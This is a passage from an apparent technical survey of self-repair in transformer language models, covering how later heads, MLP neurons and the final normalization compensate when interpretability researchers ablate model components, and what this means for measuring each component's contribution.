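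Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Ablating the head removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model compensates for 60% of the removed effect. For step 4, suppose the direct effect of a later head rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and that of an MLP layer rises from −0.20 to −0.15. These changes account for 0.2 and 0.05 of the self-repair, and the final normalization accounts for the remaining 0.05.

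The score can also be negative. In the first version of the toy network, ablating part A had a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of −3, so the self-repair was −1. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later parts do worse without the part they relied on. Repair and breakage can happen in the same run, and the score gives only their sum.

### Whole layers and factual prompts

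McGrath and colleagues published the first systematic study in 2023. They used a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They applied resample ablation at the last position to each attention and MLP layer in turn. Results varied widely from one replacement to the next, so they averaged over 15.

They expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer takes away what it adds and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and the direct effect of attention layer 20 rose substantially while those of the other later attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been making the model's top answer less likely, and they did so less after the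 ablation.

When they added up these changes for every prompt, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit after ablations in the middle of the network. A layer's direct effect best predicted the compensation for losing it at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was from prompt to prompt, not how much of the loss was restored. If later layers always restored exactly 30% of the layer's contribution, the direct effect would explain all the variance. Nearly all the compensation at layer 23 came from MLP layers that lowered the answer's logit less than before, so the most predictable repair didn't come from another attention layer taking over.

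McGrath and colleagues use two toy circuits to separate these kinds of compensation. In both, a part writes *x*, which equals the input *u* in the intact circuit, and a later part adds *f* to it:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

$$\text{erasure: } f = -x \qquad\qquad \text{self-repair: } f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With *u* = 2, and ablation setting *x* to 0, the circuits behave like this:

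| Circuit | *x*, intact | *f*, intact | Output, intact | *x*, ablated | *f*, ablated | Output, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Ablating *x* removes a direct effect of 2 from both circuits and changes neither output, so the four-step procedure gives a self-repair of 2 for both. But in the first circuit, the later part cancels everything *x* writes, so its contribution goes from −2 to 0 when *x* is ablated. In the second, *x* supplies the whole output, and the later part's contribution goes from 0 to 2. Only step 4, which measures these changes, distinguishes the two circuits.

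If a later part is a true backup, the direct effect is the better guide to what the ablated part contributed, and the total effect understates it. If the later part instead erases the ablated part's output, the total effect is the better guide. Suppose the ablated part has a direct effect of 2 and the later part erases half of it, so that *f* = −*x*/2. The intact output is 1, and ablation lowers it by 1, which is the part's net contribution. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues report combines both kinds of compensation, so we can't use it as a general correction for the effects of ablation.

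### Single heads and ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and short factual prompts are a narrow sample of the text language models process. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads in Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a million tokens of its training text. They too used resample ablation, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell by less than the head's direct effect on it.

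Any one head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens. On the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest, self-repair occurred for many later heads in several families and sizes of model. The repair was partial on average, so ablating a head still did some harm.

Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens. For two of them, the model seemed to compensate for the head's removal on average, but the amount of repair varied enormously from token to token. Another head often had a large direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to how the output changed when the head was removed. On some tokens the model overcompensated, giving the right token a higher logit without the head than with it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for every late head, fits the data.

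This is far from the 92% that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23, which was the best of 32 layers. Their prompts also all asked the model for a fact. In ordinary text, a head does different jobs at different words, so there is no reason to expect the same later parts of the model to respond each time.

Self-repair percentages are especially unstable because a head's direct effect on most tokens is close to zero. In one calculation, Rushing and Nanda limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, but an average of 30% could mean that the model restored 30% of the effect on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. It is safer to report repair in logits, for tokens on which the head has a sizeable direct effect.

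Self-repair can make ablation rank a model's parts in the wrong order if some parts are repaired more than others. Suppose one head contributes 1 logit and the model restores 80% of it, while another contributes 0.4 and the model restores none. Ablation then gives 0.2 for the first head and 0.4 for the second. Rushing and Nanda think partial repair does limited damage to the search for circuits, because researchers only have to decide which parts matter, and a few matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after some repair. This argument depends on all parts being repaired about equally, and Rushing and Nanda accept that uneven repair could lead researchers to misjudge borderline parts.

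### Dividing up the repair

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, asked whether the amount of repair depends on the size of the model. They returned to the name task and ablated retrieval heads, a broad group chosen mainly for attending to the right name. They kept these separate from copy-suppression heads, which attend to the name that earlier parts favour and lower its logit. Their accounting starts from an identity:

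$$H = D - R - B - N$$

- *D*, the deficit, is the direct effect that the ablation removes from the retrieval heads.
- *H*, the harm, is the fall in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one.
- *R* is released suppression, the amount by which the copy-suppression heads subtract less than before.
- *B* is the backup response, the net change in the direct effects of all other heads and MLP layers.
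- *N* is the change due to the final normalization.

Self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's sense is *D* − *H*, which equals *R* + *B* + *N*. This identity can't be tested, because *N* is defined as whatever the other terms leave over, but we can use it to see where the repair appears. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the model made up 0.97 logits of the loss. Released suppression (*R*) supplied 0.32 logits and the backup response (*B*) 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalization (*N*).

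To compare model sizes, the researchers used six Pythia models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Removing ten heads from each would have been an unfair comparison, because ten heads contribute between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, depending on the model. So they ablated progressively more heads in each model and interpolated to estimate what happens when the deficit reaches 0.5 logits.

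Pythia-410M recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. Pythia-12B recovered about 0.12, leaving a net loss of 0.38. Its intact logit difference was 4.32, so a loss of that size would seldom change which name ranks higher. Much of the gap in recovery came from the copy-suppression heads, which subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model when it is intact and 0.2 in the largest. The smallest model can therefore recover far more when these heads suppress less.

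Gupta and colleagues then fixed the ablations in advance, aiming for a deficit a little above 0.8 logits, and ran them on 2,000 new sentences:

| Model | Deficit *D* | Released suppression *R* | Backup response *B* | Normalization *N* | Harm *H* | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
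| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

The decline looks more abrupt than gradual. The three smaller models recovered completely, while the three larger ones recovered less than half of what was lost. Released suppression can't explain the drop, because the 1B and 1.4B models released almost none and still recovered completely. The drop coincides with a weaker response from the other attention heads, which falls from 0.75 logits at 1.4B to 0.09 at 2.8B.

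A further experiment suggests that the larger models still have backups. Gupta and colleagues picked the heads that had compensated most for the ablation and froze their outputs at the last position to their values in the intact model. The harm increased in every model. In Pythia-12B it rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, although the net response of all the attention heads had been only 0.07. Freezing the copy-suppression heads as well raised it to 1.02, more than the 0.85 that the ablation had removed, so changes in the remaining parts were adding to the harm on balance.

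The larger models therefore do have backup heads that protect the answer, but other responses offset much of their help. The helpful response was also spread over more heads in the larger models. Covering 90% of it took 34 heads in Pythia-12B and one in Pythia-1B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a response spread over many heads may include opposing changes that partly cancel, but they haven't tested this.

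### Whether the scale trend is general

The best support for a wider trend comes from an experiment in which Gupta and colleagues quantized the retrieval heads instead of zeroing them, storing their weights at lower precision as 4-bit integers. The share of the deficit that remained as harm rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In OPT, a second model family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. Zero ablation could make repair look weaker in larger models by disrupting them more, but this explanation is less plausible for quantized heads because they keep working.

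The amount of self-repair depends heavily on the ablation method. Pythia-410M recovered all of its lost performance under zero ablation but less than half under quantization. Gupta and colleagues also tried pruning, zeroing half of the eligible heads at once. Repair declined with model size when the pruned set included many of the strongest retrieval heads. With random sets, it stayed around zero, with no steady trend.

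All of these experiments use the name task, with sentences from 30 templates. The error bars cover variation between sentences but not between training runs, and there is only one Pythia model of each size. A second 1.4-billion-parameter model trained from a different random start might have fallen on the other side of the step.

Results from other tasks don't settle the matter. McGrath and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers, whereas Pythia-6.9B restored 32%. The figures aren't comparable because the two studies differ in the task, in what they ablated and in how they scored the output, but the first does show that a model of this size can make up most of a loss. Ahmad and colleagues found compensating neurons in four models of seven to nine billion parameters when the models judged whether a statement was true, but they didn't compare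 sizes.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied intact models reading ordinary text. In five of seven families, across model sizes, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites. So the opposition that an ablation might release doesn't seem to disappear in larger models. This is only indirect evidence about repair, though. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, yet GPT-2 small repairs itself on the name task.

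So far the trend has been found on one task in two families of models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Han and colleagues ablated neurons in models with up to 123 billion parameters, and it would be rash to assume that an ablation in those models shows nearly the full contribution of the missing part.

### When direct effects mislead

Every score above starts from the ablated part's direct effect, which we calculate as if the part's output stayed unchanged in the residual stream until the end. The earlier the part, the more layers can amplify, transform or remove its output.

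Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed the output of one first-layer head through a model with four layers. They measured how much of the head's output *b* was present in the residual stream *a* at each stage with

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

This ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. It was about 1 after the head wrote and stayed there through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues hid that output from them, the ratio was still 0.91, so they were responding to what the first head had written.

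The first head nevertheless had large direct effects. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", its direct effect favoured the correct answer, "bottom", over "top". Janiak and colleagues then replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and the direct effect stayed much the same. The head wasn't using the sentence, and its output favoured "bottom" by coincidence.

If we zeroed such a head, the erasing heads would have nothing to erase and the output would barely change, so the score would show almost complete self-repair of a contribution that never reached the output. For resample ablation, Rushing and Nanda often plot the head's original direct effect instead of the change in it, because they take a head's direct effect on unrelated text to be near zero. This head's direct effect on unrelated text isn't near zero, so the plot would show self-repair even though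 the ablation had removed nothing.

The direct effect of an early part can also greatly understate its contribution. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists what a direct effect leaves out, and ranks changes made by later MLP layers as the most serious omission for early heads. A head's output may point towards the answer only after an MLP layer has transformed it. Suppose an early head has no direct effect, but a later layer turns its output into 1 logit for the right name. If we ablate the head, we lose that logit, but a backup supplies 0.8 in its place. The logit falls by 0.2, so the score is −0.2 − 0 = −0.2. We would record slight breakage even though the model had repaired 80% of the loss.

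Parts that work at earlier words, such as the heads that detect the second "John" in the name task, always have zero direct effect on the prediction, so the score can't show whether the model compensates for their loss.

The same weakness affects the search for the parts that do the repair. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats it as well established that early layers give poor results when read directly as predictions. Any change in the output must arrive through some part's direct effect, so the accounts of McGrath and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues do cover the whole change. But if an early head responds to the ablation and a late head passes its signal on, these accounts attribute the repair entirely to the late head. Ahmad and colleagues think this is why earlier studies found compensating parts only in late layers.

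Their alternative is to measure a later part's total effect twice, once in the intact model and once after disturbing the earlier part. Each time, they replace the later part's activity with its activity on a matching statement that has the opposite answer, and record how much the model's verdict weakens. This measure includes the later part's effects through the layers after it, so it doesn't require those layers to leave the part's output unchanged. However, the contributions no longer add up to the change in the model's output, because the same effect can be counted for both a part and a later part that relays its signal.

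## What produces self-repair

A repair score measures how much of a loss the model made up, but the same score can have very different causes. The final normalization may have scaled up whatever was left, heads and neurons that were working against the ablated part may have stopped, or another part may have started doing the ablated part's job. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the parts that seem to take over in this last case, the one most people associate with "self-repair", were already responding to the ablated part before it was removed.

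### Rescaling by the final normalization

Normalization can compensate for an ablation even if no other component changes its output. If the ablation makes the residual stream smaller, the divisor σ also shrinks, which scales up everything left in the stream.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head with nothing after it except the normalization. (Heads in the last layer of a Pythia model qualify, because each layer's attention heads and MLP run side by side.) Let *L* be the logit of the right token, *w* that token's vector, *r* the residual stream, Δ*h* the change in the head's output, and σ′ the value of σ after the ablation. Before the ablation, *L* = *r* · *w* / σ. Afterwards the logit is

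$$L' = \frac{(r + \Delta h)\cdot w}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\left(L + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

where ΔDE = Δ*h* · *w* / σ is the change in the head's direct effect. Subtracting *L* gives the change in the logit, and subtracting ΔDE as well gives the self-repair:

$$\Delta L = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)L + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE} \qquad\qquad \text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\left(L + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

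Suppose the logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and σ falls by about 2%, so that σ/σ′ is 1.02. The self-repair is 0.02 × 11.5 = 0.23, and the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5. This makes up nearly half of the loss, although no other part of the model has changed its output. The effect is large because the ratio multiplies the whole logit. It is smaller for a logit difference, which is usually a lower number. If we replace 12 with 3.56, GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the name task, the self-repair is only 0.06.

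σ tends to fall because a head that favours the right answer often points the same way as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. σ fell on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, on 99% under mean ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

Across several models, they roughly estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens. This is a share of the direct effect, not of the repair. If a model restores 60% of a head's direct effect in total, a 30% contribution from normalization is half of the repair.

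Ahmad and colleagues report a much smaller figure, but for a different quantity. They found that normalization could account for at most 4.5% of the change in one later neuron's contribution, and they checked one such neuron in each of three models. Instead of deleting an important earlier neuron, they moved its activity towards its value on a statement with the opposite answer, and in the strongest version they moved it four times the distance to that value.

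A push of that size can make the stream longer. For example, if a stream of length 10 includes a neuron's output of length 1, and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.3, deleting the output shortens the stream to 9.75 and reversing it shortens the stream to 9.59. Pushing the output four times as far as the reversal lengthens the stream to 10.77, because the injected vector is itself large. The 4.5% comes from such a case in Qwen, where σ rose by about 12%. Normalization then shrank every contribution, including that of a neuron opposing the right answer, so the neuron appeared to oppose it slightly less. In the ordinary swap, normalization never explained more than 0.6% of the change.

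The two figures don't conflict, and Ahmad and colleagues say that their check doesn't apply to ablations that delete a part. Rushing and Nanda's estimate is therefore more relevant to someone who ablates heads. Holding σ at its value in the intact model eliminates the effect.

### Heads that stop suppressing

On the name task, a copy-suppression head works like this:

1. The name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream at the end of the sentence.
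2. A later copy-suppression head reads that prediction and attends back to "Mary" in the text.
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "Mary".

If we ablate the name movers, the head has no strong prediction to read in step 2. *Copy Suppression* found that such heads then attend about equally to the two names instead of singling out "Mary", so the logit difference partly recovers.

Reducing suppression can restore no more than the intact model suppresses. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues measured only 0.41 logits of suppression, about 9% of the intact logit difference. Ablating ten heads released 0.32 logits, most of what was available. In Pythia-410M, nearly all the suppression was gone after they removed ten heads. A head can exceed this limit only if it begins to favour the right name, as head 10.7 of GPT-2 small did when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers.

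The head follows the same rule before and after the ablation, so this mechanism doesn't need to detect damage. The rule is useful in ordinary text because it keeps the model from assigning too much probability to a repeated word.

### Neurons that stop erasing

Similarly, some MLP neurons erase part of what an earlier component writes, and stop when an ablation removes that component. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure only if the neurons are responding to the earlier component. If a third component caused both contributions, ablating the earlier component would not stop the neurons from subtracting.

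To find the neurons responsible, they ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M. For each of the tokens where that layer repaired the most, they picked out the neuron whose contribution rose most. In most cases, that neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole was usually raising that logit.

A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. When one late head in Llama-7B was ablated, the most helpful of the final layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect for more than 40% of the tokens tested. But the neurons that help most vary from text to text. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

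This selection makes the pattern look tidier than it is. If thousands of neurons move up or down a little, the largest rise on each token will always stand out. Rushing and Nanda found that about 40% of the layer's neurons changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. In three of the four models they examined, most of the top neurons had been erasing in the intact model, but in Llama-7B, on average, only the very top one had. Anti-erasure therefore explains some of the repair in MLP layers, but it is unclear how much.

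### Ablation as a dose

Suppression heads and erasing neurons both counteract the ablated part in the intact model, and the ablation reduces that opposition. The backup name movers look different because they seem to take over the ablated part's job. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this difference is an artefact of ablation. An ablation gives two measurements of a later part, with and without the earlier part. The same two measurements could come from a part that switches on when the earlier part's signal is lost or from one that always responds in proportion to that signal. To tell these apart, we need to weaken the signal in steps.

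They did this in instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, each with seven to nine billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, and the score was the margin between the logits of words such as "true" and words such as "false". In each model, the verdict depended heavily on one or two MLP neurons. Setting these core neurons to their values on the partner statement removed between 53% and 57% of the margin across true and false statements combined.

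Let *a* be a core neuron's activity on a statement and *a′* its activity on the partner. With *m* as their midpoint and Δ = *a′* − *a*, any replacement value *v* corresponds to a dose λ:

$$v = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta \qquad\qquad \lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activity unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, so it carries no information about which one the model was given. A dose of −1 sets it to its value for the partner statement.

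Standard ablations also correspond to doses on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose the dose. Suppose the neuron's activity is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of 2 × 3 / (−4) = −1.5, which goes beyond a full reversal. On the false statement, zero ablation is a dose of +1.5, which strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. If the two activities are closer together, at 3.2 and 2.8, zeroing the neuron on the first statement gives a dose of −15. The dose from mean ablation is near 0 on average if the reference set is balanced, but it can be far from 0 for a pair with a small contrast. Because doses can vary this much between prompts, there is good reason to distrust repair scores that pool many of them, regardless of the rest of the argument.

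At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron contributed to the right verdict, by giving it the value it would have on the partner statement under the matching dose. Their law says that this contribution is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here *own* is what neuron *r* contributes when the core carries no signal, and the gain γ is how strongly the neuron responds to the core. They call a neuron with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay. The contributions below follow from the intercepts and gains they published for four neurons, averaged over true and false statements.

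| Neuron | own | γ | Intact (λ = 1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) | Signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 27, no. 13033 | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |
| Mistral, layer 31, no. 8773 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.005 |
| Mistral, layer 24, no. 4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| Qwen, layer 27, no. 15192 | 0.149 | 0.049 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.100 |

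The first two neurons push the intact model away from the right verdict, and they push less as the signal weakens. The third contributes almost nothing in the intact model but supports the right verdict once the signal is gone. Someone who had only deleted the core would have called it a dormant backup. The fourth neuron is a relay.

Across the four models, Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that could respond to the core. Most were single neurons, and the rest were directions in the output of attention heads or MLP layers. Of these 81, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The lines predicted the new results with a median error of 9% of each direction's range, and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. They also tested the law on the name task in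 GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads their method could reach followed it, all with negative gains.

The wiring gives some independent evidence that the gains aren't artefacts of the procedure. Neurons whose input weights lined up more closely with what the core writes tended to have stronger gains, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But this doesn't favour either side of the dispute, since a reserve that switches on when the core's output is missing would also need connections that detect that output.

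### Limits of the dose account

Ahmad and colleagues studied one true/false task and read the answer at a single word. They chose their directions because each one raised or lowered the scores of words about truth and falsity, so we can't infer from the 52 to 16 split how common counterweights are in general. The law also holds only for doses between −1 and +1, where the core's activity stays within its normal range. The response levels off beyond a full reversal for most directions.

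The new doses lie between the ones used for fitting, so a gentle curve could also have passed the test, as the researchers acknowledge. A sharp switch would fail if it happened at the same dose for every statement. But the fits use averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements in each model, and averaging switches that happen at different doses can produce a line. For example, if a backup contributes either 0 or 1, and switches on for four statements when the dose falls below 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, its average contribution rises by 0.25 at each of those doses.

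| Dose | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is a perfectly straight line, although the backup switches on abruptly in every sentence.

The word "counterweight" can also mislead. It means a part with a negative gain, but such a part may still support the right answer at every dose. As a group, the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small favoured the right name even in the intact model, and favoured it more once Gong and colleagues removed the name movers. This is counterweight behaviour by Ahmad and colleagues' definition. So the finding that all seven heads are counterweights doesn't show that they opposed the right name before the ablation.

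### Evidence for recruited backups

Gupta and colleagues found a difference between suppression heads and backups that the dose account alone doesn't explain. In the Pythia models, they compared the usual ablation of the retrieval heads with a path cut, which removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads.

The copy-suppression heads suppressed less under the path cut, as we would expect if they read the retrieval heads' output directly. The backup heads' contributions rose after the full ablation, but hardly changed or fell slightly after the path cut. So the backup heads were responding to changes that the full ablation caused in the parts of the model between them and the retrieval heads, rather than to the missing input itself.

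This rules out the simplest version of the dose account, in which every backup reads the ablated part's output and counteracts it. A version in which the response passes through intermediate parts is still possible, because Ahmad and colleagues let the whole model respond at each dose. Gupta and colleagues don't identify the intermediate parts.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream read by the name movers contains a signal that a name is needed, which the backup name movers can also read and which the name movers normally cancel by moving the name. When they copied this stream into the place where the backups read it, the backups began to move names. This is the same as zeroing every head and MLP layer between the two. They also observed the backups moving names in ordinary text, so the backups aren't active only when the name movers fail. However, removing everything in between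 is a drastic intervention, and it doesn't show that the name movers themselves cancel the signal.

To decide between a switch and a standing response, we would need to weaken the name movers gradually on the name task and record each backup's contribution on each sentence separately. A standing response should appear at the first small reduction, whereas a switch should leave the backup unchanged until some threshold. It would be just as useful to strengthen the name movers slightly beyond their normal output. A backup with a standing response should then contribute less than usual, but one that is switched off has no contribution to reduce. Repeating both tests with the direct path cut would show whether the response depends on the name movers' own output or on an intermediate part. We would have to choose the heads before seeing how they respond.

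The existing results favour a standing response for suppression heads and erasing neurons. The evidence is mixed for backup heads. Their average response grows gradually as the name movers weaken, which counts against a single sharp threshold. But the path cut suggests they do more than oppose what the name movers write.

### Neighbouring layers that cancel

If opposition is a normal part of how models work, we should find it without ablating anything. This prediction fits the partial cancellation between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found in five of seven model families. The cancellation was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions. Most of the opposition came from MLP layers, whose outputs opposed both the MLP and the attention output of the previous layer.

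Patrawala and colleagues checked that one layer was responding to the layer before it by rescaling the earlier layer's output in the next layer's input. Doubling that output made the next layer oppose it more, and the change was close to linear. Removing it sometimes made the next layer write in the same direction as the missing output, as though replacing it. This resembles self-repair, but they caution that extreme scalings put the model in states it never normally reaches and that the replacement may have a different cause.

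The cancellation is selective. They used the layer's derivatives to estimate how it responds to small changes in each direction of its input. For many of the strongest components of the previous layer's output, the response was near −1, so the next layer would completely remove an extra unit. For others it was about +0.5, so the next layer would add to them. They suggest, but didn't test, that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. At the last digits of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million".

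These results make Ahmad and colleagues' account more plausible, because a nearly proportional opposition occurs in intact models processing ordinary text. But the results don't show that this opposition produces the self-repair seen in ablation studies, since GPT-2 repairs itself without such opposition.

### Why training produces these responses

Training rewards a model for predicting text, and ordinarily nobody ablates anything while it learns. Why, then, would it learn to compensate?

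Dropout would reward a model for having substitutes for missing components. McGrath and colleagues' results show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still encourage backups in models trained with it. But Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link dropout to the absence of cancellation between layers, because the two model families without cancellation, GPT-2 and Phi, both have dropout in their designs. The link is somewhat plausible, since a layer that always subtracts what its neighbour writes will do harm whenever the neighbour's output is missing. Testing either idea would require training the same model with and without dropout and comparing the two.

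Parts may also fail during training even without dropout. A name mover might attend to the wrong word in an unusual sentence, and a later head that supplied the right name in such cases would lower the model's error. If this explains self-repair, parts that fail often on ordinary text should be repaired more than equally important parts that rarely fail. The explanation remains a conjecture until someone makes that comparison.

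Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer treats the residual stream as a provisional guess and tries to reduce its error. Suppose a later layer closes half the gap between the current value of a logit, *x*, and a target of 4:

$$f(x) = 0.5\,(4 - x) = 2 - 0.5x$$

If earlier layers have written 3, this layer adds 0.5 and the result is 3.5. If we ablate an early part that wrote 2 of the 3, the layer receives 1 and adds 1.5, and the result is 2.5, so the model has recovered half of the 2 it lost. The layer supports the right answer both times, but the amount it adds falls linearly as its input rises, as in Ahmad and colleagues' law. It can be described as either a backup or a counterweight, so at least part of the dispute between the two descriptions is about words.

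When Rushing and Nanda add the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium back into its input, the head contributes less, and the reduction grows with the amount they add. This is some evidence for the refinement hypothesis, as it would be expected if the head added only what was still missing. Other heads contribute more when their output is added back. The hypothesis also has trouble with heads that don't seem to have substitutes, such as those that attend to the previous word, and with circuits in which one group of heads depends on another. Refinement may explain repair near the output, where many parts can write the same answer, better than it explains what happens earlier in the model.

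Gupta and colleagues propose something similar for suppression. When they read off a provisional answer after each layer, the four smaller Pythia models favoured the right name more strongly partway through than at the end. Copy suppression might correct this overshoot, and an ablation would then lift the correction. During training, suppression broadly grew and shrank with the overshoot. But the overshoot disappears if the right name is compared with the average of all other words instead of the wrong name, so it is weak evidence for the explanation.

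Models can also recover from errors in their input, and this ability might carry over to damage inside them. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLP layers to continue error-free arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The larger model still got half its answers right when 40% of the numbers in the input were corrupted. Recovery also survived the ablation of all eight heads in a single layer, on average over the layers tested. After further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, the model got half its answers right even at 90% corruption.

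So training on damaged examples improves recovery but isn't necessary for it. This weakens the case that a model must encounter failures during training before it can compensate for them. But the analogy between corrupted sequences and ablations is limited, and Garg and Beck acknowledge that the two problems are related but distinct. A long arithmetic sequence contains many examples of its rule, so a model can ignore the bad numbers and infer the rule from the good ones. An ablation removes part of what the model uses to make that inference.

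Whatever causes self-repair seems to act during pretraining. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in versions of their models that had never been trained to follow instructions. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent cancellation between neighbouring layers after 5% of pretraining, but it had begun by 21%. The effect of normalization follows from its arithmetic, so it needs no explanation in terms of training. Of the other proposed causes, iterative refinement seems the most promising because it explains compensation as a by-product of ordinary prediction, without assuming that training prepared the model for damage.

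### What this means for contribution claims

A room with a fire and a radiator on a thermostat shows why the mechanism matters. The radiator turns down when the fire is burning and up when we put it out, so the temperature stays the same. If we replace the radiator with an air conditioner that removes whatever heat the fire produces, putting out the fire still doesn't change the temperature. The fire was keeping us warm in the room with the radiator but, on balance, not in the one with the air conditioner. Yet both machines respond to the fire in the same way, giving less heat or removing more as it grows.

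We therefore can't tell from a negative gain whether an ablated part contributed unless we also know what the responding part was doing in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit difference, but ablating it lowers the difference by only 0.6. Of the 1.4 that was repaired, 0.1 comes from normalization, 0.5 from a suppression head that stops subtracting that amount in response to the ablated head, and 0.8 from a backup that wasn't adding it before. The head's net contribution in the intact model was 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. We subtract the 0.5 because the suppression was already taking place before the ablation, but not the 0.8 or the 0.1, which appeared only afterward.

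The figure of 1.5 assumes that we can separate taking away from holding back, which requires treating an output of zero as doing nothing. This is reasonable for a head that clearly writes for or against a name, but less so for the Mistral neuron that contributed 0.002 in the intact model. In Ahmad and colleagues' fit, the neuron's own support of 0.095 and its response of −0.093 to the core almost cancel. The neuron may have been idle, or two opposing influences on it may have balanced. The core contributed to the verdict in either case, but an exact figure for its contribution depends on which explanation is right.

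## Removing several parts together

If a backup hides the loss of a head, we can expose it by ablating both and comparing the joint loss with the losses from ablating each alone. Writing *L* for the fall in the output,

$$I(A,B) = L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

This difference is the interaction between A and B. In the OR gate it is 1, because only removing both inputs changes the output.

### Reading the sign

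| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
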